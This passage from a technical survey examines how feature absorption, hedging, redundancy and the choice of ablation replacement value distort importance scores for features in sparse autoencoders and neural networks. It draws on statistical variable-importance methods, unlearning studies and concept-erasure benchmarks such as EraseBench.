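Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when there aren't enough latents for every feature, one latent can reduce the reconstruction error by covering a mixture of two correlated features.

Suppose the worked example's dictionary has a single latent, no bias terms, and the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If that direction is $u$, the latent reconstructs "sings" perfectly but misses $v$ in "sang", which leaves a squared error of 1. The best single direction is $0.85\,u + 0.53\,v$, a mixture of "verb" and "past tense". It leaves squared errors of 0.28 for "sings" and 0.10 for "sang", which total less than 1.

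This inflates the broad latent's score. The earlier model that uses only tense has its threshold at 0.5 along $v$. Ablating a clean "verb" latent would not affect this model, but ablating the hedged latent lowers "sang" from 1 to 0.28 along $v$, so the model misses every past-tense verb. An experimenter who had labelled the hedged latent "verb" would attribute to "verb" 25 points that are due to tense.

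| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | One for each feature | One for two features |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Features involved | Nested | Nested or merely correlated |
| Error in the worked example | Ablating "past-tense" removes "verb" | Ablating "verb" removes part of "past-tense" |

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had been representing a feature that had no latent of its own, its output direction should shift once the new latents represent that feature. They compared this shift with the shift that random directions would produce. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536.

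In one case they added a single latent, which turned out to detect stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it detected "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files. The two seem to be nested, so ablating the "rel" latent before they added the new one would also have removed part of "stylesheet".

### Matryoshka and tree-shaped dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might use the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

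Matryoshka training penalizes absorption. Suppose the innermost dictionary contains only the "verb" latent. If that latent does not fire on "sang", the innermost reconstruction has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error falls to 1. But the innermost dictionary is also very small, which is the condition for hedging. *Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

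The paper's variant gives each level an adjustable weight. Hedging makes the broad latent more sensitive to the narrow feature and absorption makes it less so, and the right weights can make the two effects roughly cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma, a dictionary with five levels, each with about 0.75 times the weight of the next level out, did better than a standard dictionary and an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary on several measures.

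Two of their tests involve ablating latents. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the latents for one concept disrupts a probe for that concept but not probes for others. Spurious correlation removal is modelled on SHIFT. Results on the first test were best at a weight of about 0.75, but results on the second improved with higher weights, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. These tests come closer to measuring collateral damage than an absorption rate does, although neither specifically tests how ablating a narrow latent affects its parent.

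*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing in the training of Matryoshka dictionaries ensures that useful features reappear across runs or sparsity levels. If so, a latent scored in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the next dictionary trained on the same model.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Every latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only if its parent does. This rules out full absorption between a child and its assigned parent, because the parent must be active whenever the child is. As in Matryoshka training, the upper levels must also reconstruct the input on their own. If a child stops firing during training, the method assigns it to another parent.

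They show that firing patterns alone don't reliably identify which latents are nested. One latent for times of day and days of the week appeared to have a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first latent happened to be weakly active on those words. They therefore also require both the parent's and the child's output directions to align with the direction of a probe trained to separate the child's inputs from all others.

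In GPT-2, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka dictionaries, and less than TopK. They reconstructed the input better than either and contained many more parent–child pairs that met both conditions, but many of their latents never fire. An alternative design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the input best but had more absorption than TopK.

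An explicit tree could be very useful for ablation because it identifies the broad latent to hold fixed. But the second condition doesn't guarantee that the child's output excludes the parent's direction. In the worked example, the probe's direction would be roughly $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$. A child latent with output $v$ and one with output $u + v$ both align well with this direction, so a parent-child pair could meet the condition with or without partial absorption.

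### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to judge a dictionary's quality. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests dictionaries on artificial representations made from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Of these features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent, and many are also correlated.

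Of the dictionaries tested, the Matryoshka ones detected their features best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974. The Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed the input poorly, while the one-at-a-time design reconstructed it best but detected features badly. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a latent is safe to ablate.

Sparse autoencoders fall short on this benchmark even though every feature in it is a straight direction. Their defenders sometimes blame failures on language models that don't encode features this way, but that can't explain the shortfall here. Part of it comes from deliberately limiting the dictionaries to 4,096 latents, though the researchers argue that dictionaries for real models are also too small.

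Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a dictionary benefits from merging a family of features. They use "absorption" to mean that a parent feature, such as "fruit", and its children, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", collapse into one shared direction. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, both the parent and the child have latents, but the parent's fails to fire.

Their prediction comes from comparing two costs. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each made up of the shared direction plus a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed price for each active latent. Giving every child its own latent costs $\lambda k$, with no reconstruction error. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. Sharing is cheaper when

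$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.375. When both costs were computed on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. Trained dictionaries roughly matched the prediction in 12 of 16 cases.

The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but the theory required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a measure for whole families and settled its definition before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

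Their interventions are more relevant to ablation. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's representations raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. In this model, a direction labelled "apple" may therefore affect "fruit" as much as the "fruit" direction does. The researchers conclude that they can attribute the effect only to the family as a whole, and that separating parent from child would require directions at right angles to each other. Ablating the parent direction lowered the score by 0.0086, but they report no matching ablation for the child directions.

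### Measuring the effect on importance scores

None of this work on Matryoshka dictionaries, Tree SAE, SynthSAEBench or HiPACE seems to have measured how much absorption distorts importance scores, though a lower absorption rate should mean less distortion. SynthSAEBench would be a good place to measure this because its features are known. An experimenter could add a task that depends only on a parent feature, ablate the latents for its child features, and treat any score above zero as an error.

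The experiment on "short" could be a template for testing nested pairs in a language model. For each pair, one run would ablate the narrow latent as it is, and another would ablate it after removing the broad feature's direction from its output. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much of the narrow latent's importance belongs to the broad feature. In the worked example with full absorption, the first run gives 25 points and the second gives zero. But the second run requires a probe for "verb", which needs some of the labels that sparse autoencoders were meant to make unnecessary.

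## Should damage that passes through the broad feature count?

All four responses treat damage to the broad feature as an error in the narrow feature's score. Some people would count that damage as part of the narrow feature's importance, because a network that loses 12 points when someone erases "past-tense verb" loses them whatever route the damage takes. Statisticians have long had this argument about correlated inputs, and they still use several definitions of importance. Much of their work applies to a network's internal features, but refitting, one of their main tools, does not.

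### Several scores from three ablations

Suppose erasing a narrow feature lowers a network's accuracy by 12 points, erasing the broad feature lowers it by 15, and erasing both lowers it by 18. The two single losses add up to 27, which is 9 more than the loss from erasing both, so 9 points are counted in both scores. Subtracting those 9 points from each score leaves 3 for the narrow feature and 6 for the broad one.

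The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide the 18 points between the two features. It averages the loss that removing each feature adds, over every possible order of removal. Removing the narrow feature adds a loss of 12 points if it is removed first and 3 if it is removed second, so its share is 7.5. For the broad feature, the losses are 15 and 6, so its share is 10.5.

| Score | Calculation | Question |
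|---|---|---|
| 12 | measured | What does the network lose if we erase only the narrow feature? |
| 15 | measured | What does it lose if we erase only the broad feature? |
| 3 | 18 − 15 | What more does erasing the narrow feature cost once the broad one is gone? |
| 6 | 18 − 12 | What more does erasing the broad feature cost once the narrow one is gone? |
| 9 | 12 + 15 − 18 | How much of the loss do both single scores include? |
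| 7.5 and 10.5 | (12 + 3)/2 and (15 + 6)/2 | How do we split the 18 points if neither feature has priority? |

The 3 points are the narrow feature's own contribution only if the 9 shared points are collateral damage. The same three losses would arise if some predictions depended on both features, because removing either one would spoil them. In that case, removing tense while leaving "verb" intact would cause a 12-point loss. Erasing tense only among verbs would distinguish the two cases, since the loss would be 3 points if the shared damage is collateral and 12 if the predictions depend on both features.

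### Counting the whole loss

Permutation importance is a standard score for the inputs of a trained model. It shuffles one input's values across examples and measures how much worse the model predicts. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) studied this score in random forests, which average many decision trees. It found that the score overrates correlated inputs, partly because shuffling an input breaks its links with the other inputs as well as its link with the outcome.

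Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. In genetics, a marker that merely correlates with the relevant variant can still help researchers find that variant. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* calls a high score for such an input "not outright wrong", though the score may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

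The whole loss is also the right number for anyone planning to make the edit. A developer deciding whether to erase "question about nerve agents" needs to know everything the model will lose, including any chemistry. One could also argue that a past-tense verb is a verb by definition, so "verb" is part of the "past-tense verb" feature and its loss should count.

That last argument would also justify counting features that the network doesn't represent as important. One such feature is "verb with an even number of letters". Suppose that half of all verbs have it, whatever their tense. The network in the worked example doesn't encode spelling. But every word with this feature is a verb, and most other words are not, so the difference between the class means points in the same direction as the difference between verbs and non-verbs. LEACE therefore makes the same edit as it would to erase "verb".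 Every broad score becomes 0.5, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The feature gets 50 points, four times as many as tense. The whole loss is a fair measure of what an edit does, but it can't show that a network uses the distinction that defines the narrow feature.

### Holding the broad feature fixed

On the opposing view, only the narrow feature's own contribution counts. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where more complications after surgery go with more deaths. Hospitals that treat serious cases have more of both, so once we know how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of deaths.

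Their remedy, conditional permutation, shuffles an input only among examples that have similar values of the inputs it correlates with. They tested it on artificial data with twelve inputs, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of those four, one of which had no effect on the outcome. Conditional shuffling removed much, but not all, of the overstatement.

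This idea carries over well to a frozen network because it doesn't change the model. For tense, it means comparing verbs only with other verbs, as within-class erasure and sibling swaps do. The experimenter still has to decide what to hold fixed. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020), a threshold controls this choice, and moving it brings the score closer to either the whole loss or the feature's own contribution.

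A second reason to stay within groups is to avoid testing the model on cases unlike those it was trained on. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values creates examples of pregnant men. No such examples appear in the training data, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. They trained random forests to predict an outcome that depended on one input but not on a second, highly correlated input. Shuffling the irrelevant input made it look important, because many of the shuffled examples lay far from the training data. Removing tense from "sang" while leaving it a verb avoids the equivalent problem, since the result resembles other verbs.

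Holding other features fixed has a drawback, which Hooker and Mentch call the compensation effect. Suppose a linear model adds two inputs that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. By their formulas, ordinary shuffling of one input raises the average squared error by 2, while conditional shuffling raises it by only 0.38. The model gives the input the same weight in both tests, but once the other input is fixed, there is little variation left to shuffle. Similarly, if nearly all verbs in a collection were in the past tense, tense's own contribution would be small there, even in a network that used tense whenever it varied.

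### The model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) offer a way to choose between these views. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The observational version of the Shapley value still assigned body mass index some of the credit, because body mass index helps predict the inputs the model does use. The interventional version, which breaks the links between inputs, assigned it none.

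Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they set applicants' features to average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes instead of depending on which of them one model happened to use.

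Whether a network relies on tense is a question about the model, and for such questions the own contribution seems the better measure. In the worked example, ordinary erasure gives tense 12.5 points even though the model ignores it, because tense is evidence about something the model uses. The observational version gives credit to body mass index, which the model also ignores, for much the same reason. The whole loss would suit someone who wanted to know what tense reveals about the text.

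### Why refitting does not carry over

Another way to score an input is to retrain the model without it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) calls this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. LOCO fits one model with every input and another without that input, then compares their errors on new data.

LOCO estimates what Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call conditional importance. If $v(S)$ is how much better the best model with the inputs in $S$ predicts than a constant guess, then for an input $j$

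$$\text{marginal importance} = v(\{j\}) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional importance} = v(\text{all inputs}) - v(\text{all inputs except } j)$$

Marginal importance is how useful an input is by itself, which matters to someone who can take only one measurement. Someone who already has the other inputs and is deciding whether to measure one more needs to know its conditional importance, which is how much it adds to them.

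Suppose a narrow input adds 12 points by itself, a broad one adds 15, and the two together add 18. Dropping the narrow input and refitting lowers the score by only 3 points, because the new model can get the 9 shared points from the broad input. In the frozen network, erasing the narrow feature lowered the score by 12 points, because it also removed the shared points. Like LOCO, ablation removes one feature and keeps the rest, but with nested features its result can include the overlap, as marginal importance does. Anyone who reads an ablation score as conditional importance will therefore overestimate what the narrow feature adds.

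Refitting the network would not fix this. A network trained without information about tense might learn to do the task another way, so its accuracy would show whether the task requires tense, not whether the original network used it. Even retraining only the readout can change the answer, as it did in the worked example. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) removes some attention heads from networks that process video, keeps the rest of the main network frozen and trains a new linear classifier on what remains. This measures how much information a linear classifier can still extract, which may differ from what any existing readout was using.

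Another difference is that a statistician's inputs come in separate columns. Shuffling one column leaves the others unchanged, so it can't hurt a model that ignores that column. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this point about the best possible predictor, for which an input that only correlates with useful ones has a permutation importance of zero. Features inside a network aren't separated this way, so removing the narrow one can also remove some of the broad one.

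### No unique division

A third answer is that the 18 points can't be divided between the features. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) compared two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. The same is true of predictions that need both "verb" and "past tense".

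The Shapley value does divide the total into shares, and it is the only division that satisfies a certain set of axioms. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that those axioms suit the problem. One axiom requires the shares to add up to the total, but they see no reason why importance should add up when features interact. They also object that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in error when an input is missing. The Shapley value also doesn't remove the effect of correlation. In one of their examples, it is large for an input that has no effect on the outcome but is identical to inputs that do.

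Shares also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a redundant copy of one input can change every input's share without changing the model's predictions. Suppose the experimenter lists the broad feature twice under different names, so that erasing either one erases both. The narrow feature's share falls from 7.5 to 6, and the broad feature's two entries get 6 each. This is a serious problem for nested features because nobody can say how many levels there are between "word" and "past-tense verb".

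Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal to average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. For nested features, "verb" would naturally enter before "past-tense verb". With refitted models, this order gives the shared points to the broad input, which gets 15 while the narrow one gets 3. With the ablation losses, adding the features back in this order gives 6 to the broad feature and 12 to the narrow one, so the experimenter has to remove the broad feature first to give it the shared points.

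Verdinelli and Wasserman consider correcting for correlation instead, by asking what a LOCO score would be if the inputs were independent. They call this kind of correction a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases, especially where data are sparse. With nested features, the data the correction needs are missing, because "verb" and "past-tense verb" could be independent only if some past-tense verbs were not verbs.

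For two features, then, Shapley shares add little to the three measured losses, because readers can calculate the shares from the losses but not the reverse.

### When every single score is zero

Nesting mostly inflates scores, but redundancy lowers them. Suppose a network stores tense in two places, can use either, and loses 10 points only when both are gone. Removing either copy alone doesn't hurt performance, so each scores zero, and an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that the network doesn't use tense. The Shapley value would give each copy 5 points.

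Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a real case in GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", largely because of three attention heads that copy the name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

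Redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines attention heads that push vision-language models towards prior knowledge instead of what the image shows. Removing a group of 21 such heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers. In 85.5% of those cases, no single head's removal would have changed the answer. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect in that model. Some of this apparent redundancy comes from counting only changed answers. Removing a single head usually weakened the model's preference for its answer, but not by enough to change it.

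This problem affects concept erasure less than it affects removing heads or latents, because erasure removes every linear copy of a feature from the representation it edits. Copies in other layers or at other words can still hide the loss.

### Removing features singly and together

Ablating single units in an intact network can't identify a backup, however precise the measurement. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can look identical in such a network, with the same activity and the same ablation effect of zero. To tell them apart, the experimenter must remove the main unit and then retest the others. On the task with Mary and John, this method separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other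 sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

For two features, a single subtraction compares the joint loss with the separate ones:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss from removing both} - \text{sum of the single losses}$$

The interaction is −9 in the case of 12, 15 and 18 points, and +10 with two redundant copies. A negative value means the single scores count some of the loss twice, either because the erasures overlap or because some predictions need both features. A positive value means one feature can compensate for the loss of the other. An interaction of zero doesn't prove the features are independent, because overlap and compensation can cancel out.

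A network with thousands of parts has too many combinations to test them all, but testing a random sample helps. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, repeatedly removed random sets from the 22,720 filters of an image classifier. They fitted a score to each filter so that the scores in a set would add up to the effect of removing it. When they then removed new sets containing 5% of the filters, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.65. The correlation was only 0.34 when the scores came from removing one filter at a time.

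The subtraction gives the right answer for the nested features in the worked example. With LEACE, the model loses 12.5 points when tense is erased, 50 when "verb" is erased, and 50 when both are erased. Erasing tense therefore adds no loss once "verb" is gone, which is correct. For the other model, which uses only tense, the losses are 25, 0 and 25 points, so the subtraction correctly attributes all 25 to tense.

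But this method works only if the broad eraser removes everything the network uses to recognise the broad feature. LEACE failed to do this in the earlier network with one number for each kind of word, so the subtraction wrongly gave tense 50 points. The joint eraser must also do no more general damage than the single erasers do, so each of the three runs needs its own random control. Fitting the joint eraser to both labels at once is safer than applying two erasers in turn, because the second edit could reintroduce what the first removed.

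Accuracy must also have room to fall once the broad feature is gone, or the narrow feature will appear to add nothing. Small errors matter too, because the narrow feature's own contribution is a small difference between two large losses. If erasing both features caused 3 points of unrelated damage, the total loss would be 21 points instead of 18, and the narrow feature's own contribution would appear to double from 3 points to 6.

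## Where the damage comes from: lost information, unfamiliar activations or shared structure

So far, we have mostly attributed inflated scores to lost information about the broad feature, but there are two other possible causes. An ablation replaces what it removes with some value, and later layers may respond badly to that value. A network may also use the same parts for the narrow and broad features, so that an edit aimed at one also changes the other. The remedies differ, since choosing a better replacement value takes little work, while separating shared parts may require training the network differently.

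### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Methods of ablating part of a network, such as an attention head or a direction, differ in what they replace its value with. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average value over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input, chosen at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the network's performance.

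None of these replacement values depends on the current input, so under all four methods the ablated part gives later layers no information about that input. The methods still produce different scores, which Li and Janson explain by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with values in the rest of the network.

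For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and relies entirely on the ablated part. If it gives each answer a probability of one half when that part is removed, its log loss is 1 bit. If the part's value is replaced with one from a random input, the model will sometimes be certain of the wrong answer, which makes the average loss infinite. The random value contains no information about the current input, so the extra loss is all due to spoofing.

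The optimal constant follows from the same idea. Let $M(X)$ be the model's normal output, $M_a(X)$ its output when the part always has the value $a$, and $L$ a measure of how far apart the two outputs are. Then

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_a(X),\, M(X))\big] \qquad\qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

Zero ablation gives $g(0)$, and mean ablation gives $g$ at the mean. Resample ablation draws $a$ at random, independently of the input, so its score is an average of $g(a)$ over many draws. An average can't be lower than the lowest value, so no method of this kind can score below $g(a^*)$. Any excess over $g(a^*)$ must be spoofing, because $a^*$ achieves the lower loss without carrying any information about the input. There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

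### The replacement value in the worked example

The model in the worked example uses only "verb", so tense should score zero for importance. Suppose we ablate the direction that separates past-tense verbs from all other words, $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$. This direction contributes 0 to the broad score of "song", 0.31 to that of "sings" and 0.77 to that of "sang". Ablation removes these contributions and leaves those from the rest of the representation, which are 0, 0.69 and 0.23.

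| Ablation | New contribution | "song" | "sings" | "sang" | Score for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 25 points |
| Resample | that of a random word | varies | varies | varies | 25 points |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 12.5 points |
| Optimal | 0.40, for example | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.63 | 0 points |

With the best constant, every verb is above the threshold of 0.5 and every other word is below it, so the entire 12.5-point loss under mean ablation was spoofing. Enough of "verb" had survived to classify every word, but the mean left "sang" exactly on the threshold. Changing the constant has the same effect as moving the threshold, without changing the model's readout. Using the best constant doesn't hide real dependence here. For the other model, which uses only tense, no constant gives more than 75% accuracy, so ablating tense still lowers accuracy by 25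 points.

However, a constant can't restore the distance between words. "Sang" now scores only 0.23 above "song", down from 1, and in a real network the variation among words could make the two hard to tell apart. A constant also doesn't help when the experimenter erases the full set of fine labels. The model then gives every word the same answer whatever the constant, so deletion accounts for all 50 points.

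### How much the replacement value matters in GPT-2

Li and Janson measured the effect in the small version of GPT-2, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They ablated its 144 attention heads and 12 other processing blocks one at a time. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. The scores below measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones.

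| Ablation | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this one, for the median component | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | – |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the mean-ablation score and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation score come from the replacement value. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important (last column). Counterfactual ablation does well because most of the sentence stays the same, so the new value rarely conflicts with the rest. The same is true of swapping past for present tense. But counterfactual ablation needs pairs of sentences that match almost word for word, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

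The optimal score can overstate or understate the effect of lost information. Sometimes every available constant gives the model slightly misleading information, which makes the score too high. A tuned constant might also activate a mechanism that the model didn't rely on before, which makes the score too low. Li and Janson consider this unlikely in complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is less convincing here, because GPT-2 has the backup heads mentioned earlier, which take over when the main ones are missing.

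People often say that a network's response to an ablation means little because the edited activations are unlike any that occurred in training. Li and Janson point out that this objection applies to too many edits. The values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any edit produces a combination that never occurred in training, and many such edits are harmless. Familiar activations can also cause errors. For example, setting an absorbing "past-tense" latent to zero can make the activations for "sang" identical to those for "song", and the model then gives the wrong answer even though it has processed those activations many times.

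A small 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B shows how much can depend on the choice of replacement value. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and picked a latent that fires when a word or phrase repeats, as in "not too hot, not too cold". Setting one attention head's output to zero cut the latent's activity by 57%, but replacing that output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activity by 7%. Taken alone, the first result looked like good evidence that this head drives the latent. Mean-ablating any other head in that layer changed the latent's activity by no more than about 14%.

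The test covers one model and one layer, its effect sizes come from a single run, and it didn't include resample or optimal ablation. The mean-ablation result doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant, because other heads may have compensated for it. Still, the zero-ablation result is too fragile to support a claim about what drives the latent.

### Six models with different amounts of sharing

Evidence about shared structure comes mostly from unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. Unlearning often damages other knowledge too. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that every method it tested did worse when the examples to forget and the examples to keep were more entangled in the model's representations. But the more entangled cases used different examples, which may have been harder to forget for other reasons.

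In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. In every layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.

Under the special training procedure, biology articles could change only the parts of the network set aside for them. For a random tenth of the non-biology articles, the researchers switched those parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The other non-biology articles trained the whole network as usual. The researchers applied this procedure to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer they applied it, the further biology moved from other subjects in the final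 layer, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

The researchers then used three methods to make each model forget biology. To compare the models, they measured how much the loss on everything else had risen once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the most separated models with the ordinarily trained one.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
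|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology and lowers it on other text | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes biology's representations in random directions and holds others in place | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

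The evidence for weight divergence is weak because the error ranges overlap. Under representation misdirection, the model with 20% special training did about as well as the most separated ones, which doesn't fit the pattern. Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that their training may have changed more than the amount of sharing. For example, it pushes biology into a small set of parameters, which could make biology easier to remove even if its representations still overlapped with others. Despite these doubts, this is better evidence that sharing causes collateral damage than the earlier comparison.

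The last column matters most to a developer who wants to erase "question about nerve agents" and keep chemistry. But medicine and chemistry are related to biology without being broader categories that contain it. This kind of training would probably work less well on nested features, because every text about the narrow subject is also about the broad one.

*RepSelect* also argues that the use of shared representations is why unlearning damages general abilities and why forgotten knowledge returns easily. Its method removes the main components of the activations and gradients before each update, so that the update concentrates on what is specific to the knowledge being forgotten. The idea is similar to removing only what a narrow feature adds to a broad one.

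### Skills that share units

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied shared structure in small networks trained on strings of 0s and 1s. In the simple puzzles, a network had to tell whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of 1s. In the composite puzzle, it had to do the same for four such sets combined. Of 40 networks trained on both kinds of puzzle, 27 learned the composite one. None of the 40 trained on the composite puzzle alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The successful networks probably built the composite skill out of the simple ones.

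The researchers then trained networks on two families of puzzles and removed the units that mattered least to the first family. They continued as long as brief retraining could restore the network's performance on that family. The network could often recover some of its performance on the second family too, which suggests that the two families relied on some of the same units. The amount of sharing varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values. Further training with a penalty that drives whole units to zero separated the families much better, and removing units then eliminated the network's skills on the second family.

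Language models may be similar. Michaud and colleagues removed units from Llama 3.2 1B to make a smaller model for Python code. After some further training, a model with random units removed did about as well as one with the units of lowest estimated importance removed. But they used a simple removal method, and a better one might have found units specific to Python.

These results are good reason to distrust the scores of single units. They are weaker evidence against erasing directions, because two features can use all the same units and still lie at right angles. The composite puzzles also suggest that damaging a broad skill can harm a narrow one. If a network builds a narrow skill from simpler ones, damaging the simpler skills should harm it, but removing only the narrow skill's last step could leave the simpler ones intact. In contrast, linearly erasing a narrow feature nested within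 a broad one harms the broad one.

### Erasing "cat" from an image generator

The spread of damage through a family of concepts is easy to see in an image generator. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and introduced a benchmark, EraseBench, to test the results. After erasing "cat", they asked for cats, narrower kinds of cat, other felines, and houses and hot-air balloons. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised what they had asked for.

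| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 77 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

Houses and balloons stayed at 100% with every method, so the damage was not general. Ideally, erasing cats would also erase kittens, tabbies and British Shorthairs but leave other felines intact. Only Receler came close to erasing all the narrower kinds of cat, but it also erased most of the lynxes, tigers and panthers. AdvUnlearn left tigers almost untouched but also left 87% of the kittens. Erasing a broad concept by name doesn't reliably erase the narrower concepts it includes.

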